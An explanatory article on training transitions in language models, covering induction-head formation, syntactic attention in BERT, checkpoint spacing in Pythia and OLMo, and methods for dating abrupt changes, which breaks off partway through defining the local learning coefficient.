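# Candidate Training Transitions in Language Models and the Evidence Needed to Verify Them

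## What is a training transition, and why does it need a verified mechanism?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the possible continuations of a text. It acquires most of this ability in pretraining, a long process in which a program adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) in many small steps. The model improves gradually on average, but particular abilities and internal mechanisms sometimes appear much faster. A *training transition* is a change in a model's internal structure or behaviour that happens over a short period compared with the training before and after it.

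The best-established example of a training transition is the formation of induction heads, components that continue a repeated sequence by copying. Researchers have reported many other abrupt changes, but most are still *candidate transitions*, meaning that nobody has established their mechanism, date or causal role. A *verified, dated transition* has a tested mechanism and a stated training interval in which it occurs. The distinction matters most to people who build methods for dividing a training run into stages, because they can only check a method on runs whose stages are already known.

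### Prediction, loss and checkpoints

A language model processes text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At every position, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. One example is the unfinished sentence "Dr Varga rang the clinic, and the clinic rang Dr", where we treat each word as one token for simplicity. After the final "Dr", a model that has learned only general word frequencies will spread its probability over many surnames, while a model that uses the context will put most of it on "Varga".

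The *loss* at a position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed. If the model gave "Varga" a probability of 0.01, the loss is 4.6; at 0.5, it is 0.7. The total loss is the average over a large sample of text, and training aims to lower it. Each *training step* computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts the weights slightly in a direction that lowers that loss.

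Researchers measure training time in steps or tokens, and converting between them requires the batch size. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained every model in their suite on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or 2,097,152 tokens per step. A run with smaller batches has processed less text by step 1,000, so readers need the batch size to know how much text a model had processed when a transition occurred.

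A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the model's weights at one training step. Someone who studies a run after it has ended usually has only the checkpoints, so the spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely they can date a change.

### Inside the model

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each token position and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to it. The running total is the *residual stream*. Leaving out some rescaling, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write its value after layer $\ell$ as

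$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right).$$

Here $h_0$ encodes the token itself, $\text{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the attention heads in layer $k$, and $\text{MLP}_k$ is the output of a small network that processes each position separately. Because these contributions are added together, a researcher can isolate one and study what it does.

*Attention heads* move information between positions. At each position, a head assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then copies forward a weighted mixture of the information stored there. In the example, a head at the final "Dr" that puts most of its weight on "Varga" can copy the name forward and raise its probability. To find "Varga", the head needs information that it followed an earlier "Dr". A *previous-token head* in a lower layer can supply this information because it attends mainly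 to the token immediately before the current one. The two heads then form a *circuit*, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation.

A head may attend to "Varga" without having any effect on the prediction. *Ablation* tests for an effect: the researcher removes the head's output, or replaces it with its average over many texts, and measures how far the probability of "Varga" falls. *Patching* asks something more specific. The researcher runs the model on a second sentence, with "Dr Lindt" in place of "Dr Varga", takes the head's output from that run and inserts it into the run on the original sentence. If the prediction moves from "Varga" towards "Lindt", the head was carrying the name. With $M$ standing for the log-probability of "Lindt" minus that of "Varga", the usual score is

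$$\frac{M_{\text{patched}} - M_{\text{original}}}{M_{\text{Lindt run}} - M_{\text{original}}}.$$

Suppose $M$ is −4 on the original sentence, +4 on the Lindt sentence and +2 after patching. The score is 6/8, so this one head accounts for three quarters of the difference. Real circuits are seldom this simple. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of a behaviour's variance. Other components often duplicate a head's work, so ablating the right head may change very little.

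### Loss, behaviour and structure can change separately

A report that a model suddenly learned something may refer to a change in the total loss, in one behaviour (how often "Varga" is the top prediction) or in an internal structure (how much an attention head attends to the position of "Varga"). These are easy to confuse, and they do not always change together.

Even in a favourable case, different measures of a transition can change at slightly different times. In *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) trained a model of 125 million parameters and tracked several measures of induction. All of them changed abruptly at about the same time, but the model's prediction accuracy rose slightly later than its heads' attention scores. Part of the reason is that accuracy counts a prediction as correct only when the correct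 token ranks first. If that token climbs from last place in a vocabulary of 50,257 to second place, accuracy on that prediction is still zero.

The gap is much wider in grokking, which researchers have studied mostly in small networks trained on tasks such as modular arithmetic. Such a network fits its training examples early, performs near chance on new ones for a long time, and then improves on them sharply. Barez and colleagues describe measurements inside these networks that show the general-purpose circuit growing gradually throughout the plateau. They also describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads developed induction-like behaviour gradually and the sharp change appeared only in their combined effect. A sudden change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that any single component changed suddenly.

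### How many jumps make a smooth curve

The opposite error is to look at a smooth loss curve and conclude that nothing abrupt happened. A small invented case shows why this fails. Suppose a model acquires a hundred separate skills, each in an instant. Skill $k$ matters for a fraction $0.1/k$ of all tokens, and its arrival cuts the loss on those tokens by 2, which multiplies the probability of the right token by about seven. Suppose too that every skill takes the same number of relevant examples to learn, so that a skill half as common takes twice as long, and skill $k$ arrives at step $1{,}000 \times k$. If the total loss starts at 4, then after $K$ arrivals it stands at

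$$4 - 0.2\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{K}\right).$$

| Step | Skill that arrives | Share of tokens it affects | Drop in total loss | Total loss afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 0.200 | 3.800 |
| 2,000 | 2 | 5% | 0.100 | 3.700 |
| 5,000 | 5 | 2% | 0.040 | 3.543 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 1% | 0.020 | 3.414 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.5% | 0.010 | 3.280 |
| 50,000 | 50 | 0.2% | 0.004 | 3.100 |
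| 100,000 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.002 | 2.963 |

The total falls steeply at first and then ever more slowly, like an ordinary loss curve. It shows no distinct drop at step 50,000, even though the loss on two tokens in every thousand collapsed at that step. If each skill grew steadily over a thousand steps instead of arriving all at once, and finished at the same step as before, checkpoints taken every thousand steps would record the same totals. The loss curve is therefore compatible with either a hundred transitions or none.

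The example is a toy version of the quantisation model of Michaud and colleagues (2023), which treats learning as the acquisition of discrete units that occur at different frequencies in the data. Barez and colleagues use that model to explain how abrupt changes can be invisible in the aggregate loss, and they conclude that a flat derivative of the loss is no evidence against a transition. Only an unusually large event, such as the formation of induction heads, shows up as a small bump.

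### What the public checkpoints can resolve

Researchers need saved weights to study changes inside a model that the loss curve doesn't show, and few training runs have them for the earliest steps. Biderman and colleagues saved each Pythia run at step 0, at every power of two from 1 to 512, and then every 1,000 steps up to step 143,000. Each run therefore has 154 checkpoints over about 300 billion tokens, and the models range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

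Pythia's checkpoints are close together at the very start of training but soon spread out. The model processes 537 million tokens between the checkpoints at steps 256 and 512, about a billion between steps 512 and 1,000, and 2.1 billion between consecutive checkpoints after that. Barez and colleagues put the formation of induction heads at 2.5 to 5 billion tokens in the models where researchers first described it. A change that spanned the same window in a Pythia run would have one checkpoint inside it, at step 2,000.

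The original suite has only one run for each model size and version of the training data, so it cannot show whether an event recurs at the same point under a different *seed*, the random number that fixes a run's initial weights or data order. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added nine runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on the same schedule, varying both the initial weights and the batch composition. With the existing runs, that gives ten seeds per size. Two of the fifty runs, both at 410 million parameters, had loss spikes and ended with outlying accuracy, so a date based on a single run may be unreliable. The collection includes no models larger than 410 million parameters. Van der Wal and colleagues also list alternatives, including ten GPT-2 runs by Karamcheti and colleagues (2021), which have about 600 checkpoints each but cover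 only two sizes.

The OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2) come with open data and many checkpoints. But according to Aoyama and colleagues, the first generation has a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, and the earliest one after training begins comes at 4 billion tokens, probably after induction heads form. They judged Pythia the only available model family with early enough checkpoints for their purpose.

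AI2's code repository describes the spacing of OLMo 2 checkpoints as "at minimum every 1000 training steps", but those for the one-billion-parameter model seem to be further apart. AI2 later released a supplement, *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training*, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps from 0 to 37,000, about 2.1 billion tokens apart. The official run shares only the checkpoints at steps 0, 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 with it. The supplement is a rerun from the same initial weights, but training at this scale is not fully deterministic, and AI2 warns that the two runs differ. The timing of a transition measured in the rerun is therefore at best an estimate for the official model. The rerun also has no checkpoints between zero and 2.1 billion tokens, so it cannot separate events that early in training.

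### Why a detector needs known answers

Several methods divide a training run into stages without anyone specifying in advance what marks a stage. For example, van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint in a few statistics and fitted a hidden Markov model, which assigns each checkpoint to one of a fixed number of states. They used five states for all model sizes. Stable runs passed through the five states in order, which gives four boundaries whatever happens in the network. In the 14-million-parameter models, the boundaries fell at about steps 5,000, 38,000, 72,000 and 108,000.

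It is unclear whether anything in particular happens at these boundaries. In the models of 160 million parameters, the first boundary came at step 2,000 for every seed. It could be related to the circuits that other researchers have seen appear in Pythia models between roughly steps 1,000 and 5,000. But the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also finishes its initial rise at around step 2,000 in every run, and van der Wal and colleagues note that the shift in the models' internal representations peaks at that point as well. A boundary that marks a new circuit would look the same as one that marks the end of this rise, and both would repeat equally well across seeds. Van der Wal and colleagues suggest that the early boundaries may be too regular to reveal any connection with circuits, and that experiments which intervene on training may be necessary.

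A set of verified, dated transitions would let researchers measure how many known events the method finds and how often it reports a boundary where nothing happened. If the "known" events were instead identified from bends in a curve, agreement would show only that two curves bend together, perhaps because both respond to the learning rate. The list would also omit events that leave no visible bend, so correct detections of those events would count as false alarms.

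A recent claim about Pythia illustrates the problem. In *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, Song, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the geometry of internal representations at 19 checkpoints from one training run of a 1.4-billion-parameter model. Between steps 256 and 512, the share of deep-layer states in the region typical of trained models jumped from almost zero to the vast majority. In the same interval, a coefficient for how far the movement at one layer carries over to the next fell to nearly zero. The rate at which the paths of different texts through the layers converge turned positive without a jump. Song and colleagues interpret this as a phase transition and compare it to the formation of induction heads.

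The change may well be real, but Pythia has no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512, so it could have taken anywhere from one step to all 256. A geometric description also does not identify the components responsible. Induction heads are an obvious candidate. Aoyama and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts their onset from batch size and context length, and for Pythia it gives about step 390, which is between the same two checkpoints. But anything else that developed in that interval would fit the timing just as well. Distinguishing these explanations would require retraining the model with induction heads prevented from forming, saving it more often, and checking whether the geometry still changes.

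## What has been shown about the formation of induction heads?

Induction heads form abruptly and early in pretraining, and in very small models researchers can identify the circuit behind them from the weights. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) presents most of the evidence, and uses it to argue for a broader claim, that induction heads account for most of a model's ability to use its context. The case for this claim is much stronger for small models than for large ones. Induction heads can serve as a reference transition even if the broader claim is false.

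### How the two heads work together

The sentence about Dr Varga has the form A B … A, with "Dr" as A and "Varga" as B. At the second "Dr", the circuit works in three steps:

1. In a lower layer, the previous-token head attends from "Varga" to the "Dr" before it, and writes that token's identity into the residual stream at "Varga". This position now holds two pieces of information: its own token and the token that came before.
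2. In a higher layer, the induction head compares the current token with the preceding-token information at every earlier position. The best match is at "Varga", because the token before it was also "Dr", so most of the head's attention goes there.
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position forward, which raises the probability of "Varga".

In step 2, the head compares a *query* $q_i$, computed from the current position $i$, with a *key* $k_j$, computed from each earlier position $j$. Its attention to $j$ grows with the product $q_i \cdot k_j$. In an induction head, the query encodes the token at position $i$, while the key encodes the token at position $j-1$. Because the key is computed only from the residual stream at position $j$, a head in an earlier layer must first copy the preceding token's information there. A standard one-layer transformer therefore cannot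 form induction heads.

The circuit works for any tokens A and B, including pairs that never occurred in training. Olsson and colleagues therefore tested heads on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word statistics don't help. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (*prefix matching*) and its output favoured the token it attended to (*copying*). The prefix-matching score is a head's average attention to the position just after the earlier occurrence. Aoyama and colleagues, for example, computed it on a string of 50 random tokens that appears twice.

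This definition describes behaviour, and more than one circuit can satisfy it. In the small attention-only models whose weights Olsson and colleagues had analysed, every induction head used the previous-token mechanism. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head attends to the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends one place further along.

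### An abrupt change in models of many sizes

The study covered 34 transformers, with one training run each. The small models had one to six layers, and some of them were *attention-only*, meaning that they had no MLPs. The full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. To measure how much a model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues compared its average loss at the 50th and 500th tokens of a text:

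$$\text{in-context learning score} = L_{50} - L_{500}.$$

They chose these two positions somewhat arbitrarily, but other choices gave the same pattern. In models with more than one layer, the score rose sharply from below 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed about constant. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50. Prefix-matching scores rose in the same window, and the loss curve showed a visible bump. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

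The effect on individual tokens is more informative than the averages. On the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, the models became much better at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying from earlier in the text would produce that error, but a general improvement in language modelling would not.

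The date of the change is less precise than the single window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens suggests. Olsson and colleagues saved the small models every 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, and put the change in these models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens. They saved the full-scale models only 14 or 15 times, at intervals that doubled. Most of these models have consecutive checkpoints at 2.15 billion and 4.3 billion tokens, so only one checkpoint falls inside the window. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it is less surprising for two curves to rise together when each has only 15 points.

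The timing calls for caution for other reasons too. Olsson and colleagues concluded that no scheduled change in training caused the transition, but the learning rate in the small models was still rising over the first 1.5 billion tokens, which overlaps with the start of the transition. All models trained on a given dataset also saw the same text in the same order. A second set of small models, trained only on books, went through the same transition, so the dataset is unlikely to be the cause. Without repeated runs, though, the study cannot show how much the timing varies by chance.

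### Do induction heads cause the improvement?

If induction heads produce the gain in in-context learning, making them easier to form should bring the gain forward. Olsson and colleagues tested this with a change of architecture that they called *smeared keys*. Each head's key became a mixture of the keys at the current and previous positions:

$$\tilde{k}_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \left(1-\sigma(\alpha)\right)k_{j-1}.$$

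Here $\alpha$ is a number that each head learns, and $\sigma$ converts it to a proportion between 0 and 1. A head with a low $\sigma(\alpha)$ can match on the preceding token without a previous-token head. One-layer models should therefore be able to form induction heads, and two-layer models should form them sooner. Consistent with this, in-context learning now developed in one-layer models and developed earlier in two-layer models.

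The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than two curves rising together, because the researchers changed something the circuit depends on and the transition moved. It is not conclusive, since smeared keys would also help any other mechanism that uses the preceding token. The researchers trained smeared-key models with only one and two layers, so the experiment shows little about large models.

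As a more direct test, Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations of attention heads across the small models and their checkpoints. In small attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the transition to the end of training. Removing most other heads raised the in-context learning score, probably because a model that is worse at ordinary prediction can improve more with context. A high score therefore does not necessarily mean a better model.

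MLPs make the ablation results harder to interpret, because a head's output may matter mainly through its effect on a later MLP. There are no ablations for the full-scale models. The compute needed for a full set of ablations grows as the 1.33 power of the number of parameters, so a model ten times larger would need about 21 times as much.

Olsson and colleagues gave three further arguments. In their 13-billion-parameter model, some heads that copied random sequences also handled translation or matched abstract patterns. The known circuit could plausibly support such behaviour by matching similar tokens instead of identical ones. Finally, the measurements looked similar in small and large models. The table gives their grades for all six arguments as evidence that induction heads account for the *majority* of in-context learning.

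| Argument | Small, attention-only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | – |
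| The same heads perform abstract tasks | – | – | Plausibility |
| The circuit explains the behaviour | Weak, mechanistic | – | – |
| Small and large models look alike | – | – | Analogy |
| **Overall** | **Strong, causal** | **Medium, causal** | **Medium, correlational** |

"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" rates the evidence for the weaker claim, that induction heads contribute to some in-context learning, as strong and causal in small models both with and without MLPs, and as medium in large models.

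The main alternative for large models is that several mechanisms form at the same time. Induction heads require the model to combine heads in different layers. Once it can do that, other circuits that need the same ability may also form, and together they could contribute more than induction heads do. Work by Yin and Steinhardt (2025), cited by Aoyama and colleagues, gives some independent reason to take this seriously. It found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, performs the kind of in-context learning in which a model picks up a task from a few examples. If several mechanisms do form together, the estimated timing of the transition would still be correct, but induction heads would be only part of what formed then.

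### A second reference case: syntactic attention in BERT

That study did not test what a model fails to learn when induction heads are prevented from forming during training. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment on another structure in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*. They studied BERT, a *masked* language model, which predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. Some of its heads specialise in grammatical relations. At the word "nests", for instance, one head might attend to "ugly", which describes the nests, and another to the verb "builds". Chen and colleagues call this specialisation *syntactic attention structure*.

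For each grammatical relation, the attention measure is how often the best head's strongest attention links a word to the word it depends on. BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is acceptable, measures grammatical ability. In all three seeds, the attention measure rose abruptly as the loss began to fall steeply, between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps (about 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens, with batches of 256 sequences of 512 tokens). BLiMP accuracy began to rise shortly afterwards, while the loss was still falling.

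Chen and colleagues dated each change by the sharpest upward bend in its curve $f$:

$$\text{break}(f,\Delta)=\arg\max_t \left\{\left[f(t+\Delta)-f(t)\right]-\left[f(t)-f(t-\Delta)\right]\right\}.$$

This formula gives a date for any curve, even a smooth one, so evidence that a change was abrupt has to come from the curves themselves. Chen and colleagues checked that the jumps remain when they replace accuracy with continuous measures, so the jumps don't come only from scoring each answer as right or wrong.

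They then interfered with the structure during training by adding a term to the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{prediction}} + \lambda \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in D(i)} \gamma(i,j).$$

Here $D(i)$ is the set of words that depend grammatically on word $i$, and $\gamma(i,j)$ is the highest attention weight between the two words. A positive $\lambda$ penalises attention between grammatically related words, while a negative one rewards it. These are the averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps:

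| Training | Prediction loss | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Structure suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 |

When the structure was suppressed throughout training, neither the attention measure nor BLiMP accuracy showed a clear jump. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical ability, but the results don't fully support this. The suppressed model still scored 0.67 on BLiMP, where guessing would score 0.5, so it learned a good deal of grammar another way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the model eventually finds alternatives for some of these abilities. Encouraging the structure left BLiMP accuracy unchanged, and among normally trained models, the amount of structure did not correlate with accuracy across seeds. The penalty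 used to suppress the structure may also have done other damage, since it discourages attention between related words whatever the model uses that attention for.

The timing of the intervention also mattered. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty after 3,000 steps, the structure appeared sooner and more strongly, and the loss at 100,000 steps was slightly lower than normal, although this advantage faded with longer training. If the penalty stayed in place, the loss had a separate drop at around step 6,000, apparently because the model had found another strategy. When they lifted the penalty after this drop, the jump in syntactic attention never occurred. Lifting it during the drop produced the worst models. One transition can therefore prevent a later one, and changing the training setup at the wrong moment can have lasting effects.

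The BERT case has the more direct test of what a structure contributes during learning, but the structure's mechanism is less well understood because the measurements show where heads attend, not what they write or how later layers use it. The evidence also comes from a kind of model that few people now train. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) looked for both structures in ordinary left-to-right models. Each appeared abruptly, and an improvement in the corresponding ability followed. The paper treated the two structures as signs of a single transition, which suggests that their effects may be hard to separate in these models.

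### What determines when induction heads form

The transition that Aoyama and Wilcox measured came at about 64 million tokens in small GPT-2-style models and about 2 billion in Pythia. They found that batch size was part of the reason. Aoyama and colleagues followed this up by varying both batch size and context length. Their formula for the onset, in steps, is

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}},$$

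where $B$ is the number of sequences in a batch and $C$ the number of tokens in a sequence. Doubling the batch size brings the onset forward by about 23% in steps, but delays it by about 55% in tokens. Doubling the context length gives 35% fewer steps and 30% more tokens. Model size made no significant difference, and predicted and observed onsets correlated at 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Aoyama and colleagues repeated six of the configurations with three seeds each and found little variation.

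The formula may not hold far outside the tested settings. The small models of Olsson and colleagues had a context of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per batch. With those values, the formula gives an onset at about step 360, or 0.4 billion tokens, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. The two studies define onset differently, which could explain some of the gap. Longer contexts also make it harder to find the right earlier token, and Aoyama and colleagues report signs that this can delay the formation of induction heads.

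The data affects whether induction heads form. None formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, probably because short passages contain too few repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues then kept the batch size and context length fixed and varied the proportion of passages that contained a repeated pair. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly change when the rise began. The heads did not form at 30%, the lowest proportion they tried.

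To separate the factors further, they trained 60 models on artificial text generated from the word-pair statistics of real English. They varied two quantities:

- **Frequency:** the share of tokens that repeat an earlier token A, as in A B … A.
- **Reliability:** how often the same B follows again.

Their fitted boundary for the formation of induction heads is approximately

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

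B has to follow again about 37% of the time if one token in ten is such a repeat, and about 89% of the time if only one in a hundred is. But repetition is not sufficient. In experiments on fully synthetic text where each token was otherwise independent of the one before, no head reached a high prefix-matching score, even with both quantities at 0.9. Other measures did show partial induction-like behaviour.

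These results can help researchers test methods for detecting stages. Researchers can predict roughly when induction heads will form and save more checkpoints around that point. They can also shift the transition by changing the batch size, or prevent it by removing repetition, and see whether the detected boundary moves or disappears. Because the onset depends on these settings, researchers should not apply the window of 2.5 to 5 billion tokens to other training runs.

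### If the heads change, what is the transition?

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, a single-author preprint, Xu (2026) reports that most of the heads that form during the transition are not the ones doing induction at the end of training. The study follows Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu describes ten checkpoints per model, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, though the limitations section gives eight for OLMoE.

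At each checkpoint, Xu tested every head on 2,000 sequences of random tokens. Each sequence contained a pair of tokens, A B, among other random tokens and ended with a second A. A head passed if its attention to B was at least 50 times a baseline for other positions. Xu also ran similar tests for other types of head, including previous-token heads and attention sinks, and measured how varied each head's output was.

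To compare the heads that passed at the first checkpoint where any did (the formation set) with those that passed at the end (the final set), Xu used the Jaccard index:

$$J = \frac{\text{number of heads in both sets}}{\text{number of heads in either set}}.$$

The index was 0.33 for Pythia, 0.33 for OLMo and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when Xu varied the threshold from 30 to 100. In OLMoE, the two strongest heads at formation fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times, while another head rose from 25 to 165 times. In OLMo, heads joined but none left.

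These percentages are based on very few heads. Xu's counts suggest that Pythia had five heads in the formation set and three in the final one, with two in common. OLMo appears to have gone from one head to three, and OLMoE from five to four, again with two in common. One head more or less would change the index considerably. Only the strongest heads pass the 50-fold threshold. In Pythia, 33 to 43 heads scored above the noise level at most of the checkpoints Xu examined, and nobody has reported how much that larger group changed. Each model's results also come from a single training run.

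The preprint is also inconsistent about when the first heads pass. For Pythia, the text gives about 6 billion tokens, but one table shows a third of the final heads already passing at 0.5 billion, and in a separate measurement one head was at 125 times the baseline by 2.1 billion. This uncertainty affects the main result because the formation set depends on the first checkpoint at which heads pass.

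A head could also lose its typical attention pattern and still contribute to induction. Xu tested this by ablation. In Pythia, removing the heads that later lost this pattern lowered accuracy on the synthetic task by 10.2 percentage points when induction heads formed, but had no detectable effect at the end of training, when those heads attended mainly to the first token. In OLMoE, removing the equivalent heads still lowered accuracy by 4 points at the end of training. By then, the two strongest attended to the previous occurrence of the current token.

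Xu argues that these OLMoE heads had moved to a different role in the induction circuit. That is possible, but Olsson and colleagues describe finding the previous occurrence as part of an alternative mechanism, seen in GPT-2, that relies on position information in the residual stream. They note that this mechanism is not available to models that don't put position information there, and Llama-style models like OLMoE don't add it directly. Someone would need to trace how the later heads use these heads' output before accepting Xu's explanation.

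If Xu's finding holds up, the transition cannot be the formation of one particular set of heads. It is better defined as the interval in which a model goes from having no working induction heads to having some, whichever heads they are. This definition assumes that the ability persists, as Xu believes. The synthetic test does not show this very clearly. Accuracy must have been at least 10% at formation, because ablation removed that much, but it was only about 4 to 5% at the end of training. The steady in-context learning scores that Olsson and colleagues measured are better evidence, although other mechanisms could have kept those scores up.

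Dating the transition requires testing every head at every checkpoint. A researcher who only traces the final heads back through training will miss any that were important early but not later, and may date the transition too late. A detection method might also report a boundary long after induction heads first formed, because some heads had replaced others. That boundary would reflect a real change in the model, but it should not count as detecting the formation of induction heads.

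## How are candidate transitions found?

Researchers usually find a candidate transition by measuring something at every checkpoint and looking for a point where it changes quickly. They may measure the loss, a particular ability, the similarity between a model's activations at different times, or the geometry of the loss around the current weights. Each method can help locate a candidate transition, but none identifies a mechanism, and two methods applied to the same run can point to very different times in training.

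### Loss curves and behaviour scores

Most transitions are too small to show up as a bump in the total loss, so some researchers look at the loss on individual examples instead. Barez and colleagues describe POLCA, a method by Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026). It splits the changes in each example's loss along a few directions in which the weights move during training, then groups examples whose losses follow similar paths. The groups correspond to concepts that the model learned abruptly, with no matching bump in the total loss.

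A behaviour score measures one ability chosen in advance, such as in-context learning or accuracy on BLiMP. It can reveal changes that are hard to see in the total loss, but the scoring rule can create a jump even when the model improves steadily. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all five of its tokens are right. If the probability of each token rises steadily from 0.5 to 0.9, the success rate goes from 3% to 59%, and three quarters of that gain comes in the second half of the rise. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that reported "emergent" abilities come from scoring rules like this. Barez and colleagues accept this explanation for some cases, but note that other researchers have found sharp changes in continuous measures.

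### Change-point tests

A change-point test is a statistical procedure for finding where a series of measurements shifts from one typical level to another. It replaces judgement by eye with a fixed rule, but different rules can place the shift at very different points in training.

Manna, Snyder and Tabor (2026), in *How Large Language Models Get Stuck*, trained a model of Meta's OPT design on 100 million words and applied two tests to its progress in the 67 categories of BLiMP. At each checkpoint, they measured a gap $\delta$ between how surprising the model found the grammatical and the ungrammatical sentences. Their version of a test called CUSUM picks the checkpoint $t$, out of $T$, with the largest difference between the average gap before and after it:

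$$\text{CUSUM}_t = \left|\frac{1}{T-t}\sum_{i=t+1}^{T}\delta_i - \frac{1}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\delta_i\right|.$$

The other test came from a software package called *ruptures*, which divides the series so that the measurements within each segment are as alike as possible. These are some of the dates, in a run of 30,800 steps:

| BLiMP category | CUSUM | ruptures |
|---|---|---|
| Transitive verbs | 350 | 6,850 |
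| Adjunct islands | 2,300 | 4,900 |
| Determiner–noun agreement | 20,000 | 6,850 |
| Causative verbs | 30,000 | 8,200 |

This form of CUSUM gives no extra weight to long segments, so a few unusual checkpoints near either end can produce the largest difference. This may explain the dates of 350 and 30,000. The ruptures dates take only five values across 44 categories, although the run had other checkpoints in between. Perhaps the model learned much of its grammar at a few moments, or perhaps the software only considered some of the checkpoints. Like the formula that Chen and colleagues used for BERT, CUSUM gives a date for any curve, even a smooth one.

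In *The Ignition Index*, Rahbar (2026) reports a training transition based on a change-point test. Rahbar trained a simple classifier at each layer of a model to read a linguistic property from the residual stream, then fitted an S-shaped curve to the classifiers' accuracies across layers. The index is the steepness of that curve. Rahbar computed it at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models and applied PELT, a test that looks for the best division into segments while penalizing each extra boundary. In the 410-million-parameter model, the test put a boundary at step 256, with an average index of 39.6 before it and 66.0 after it. The test found no boundary in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

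The boundary in the smaller model may depend on a single bad measurement. At step 1,000 the index was nearly 300, the highest value the procedure allows, and Rahbar considers this a likely fitting artefact. Ten of the 19 checkpoints fall at or after step 256, and without the one at step 1,000 their average index would be about 40, the same as before the boundary. From step 4,000 onwards the index was mostly between 10 and 30, lower than at the start.

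The larger model's index changed far more, but the test found no boundary. The index lay between 100 and 291 from step 128 to step 1,000, then fell to almost zero by step 4,000. Song and colleagues saw an abrupt geometric change in a model of this size between steps 256 and 512. With so few checkpoints and such noisy values, neither the boundary in the smaller model nor its absence in the larger one is strong evidence about whether a transition occurred.

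### Similarity of activations

Researchers can also compare a model's activations at two checkpoints without choosing an ability to test. They run the same texts through both checkpoints and compute the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. A grid of these comparisons across many checkpoints often shows blocks of similar checkpoints, and the edges between blocks are candidate transitions.

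*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) combined this method with grammatical accuracy to choose checkpoints for closer study. In Pythia 1B, both measures changed between 128 million and 4 billion tokens (roughly steps 64 to 2,000), and accuracy on BLiMP rose from about 50% to above 90%. That interval includes the expected onset of induction heads, but also everything else the model learned in that time. In OLMo 1B, the changes were more spread out, at about 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. Accuracy then mostly levelled off while the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion tokens, so activations can change without a visible change in ability.

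Checkpoint spacing also affects these grids. Two checkpoints 1,000 steps apart tend to differ more than two that are 10 steps apart, so an edge may appear just because the spacing widens there.

### The local learning coefficient

The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) describes the geometry of the loss around one setting of the weights. Starting from a setting with low loss, some changes to the weights raise the loss immediately, while others leave it almost unchanged. The more the weights can change without raising the loss, the more *degenerate* the geometry is, and the lower the LLC.

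The formal definition uses volume. Let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ above the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\log \tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1},$$

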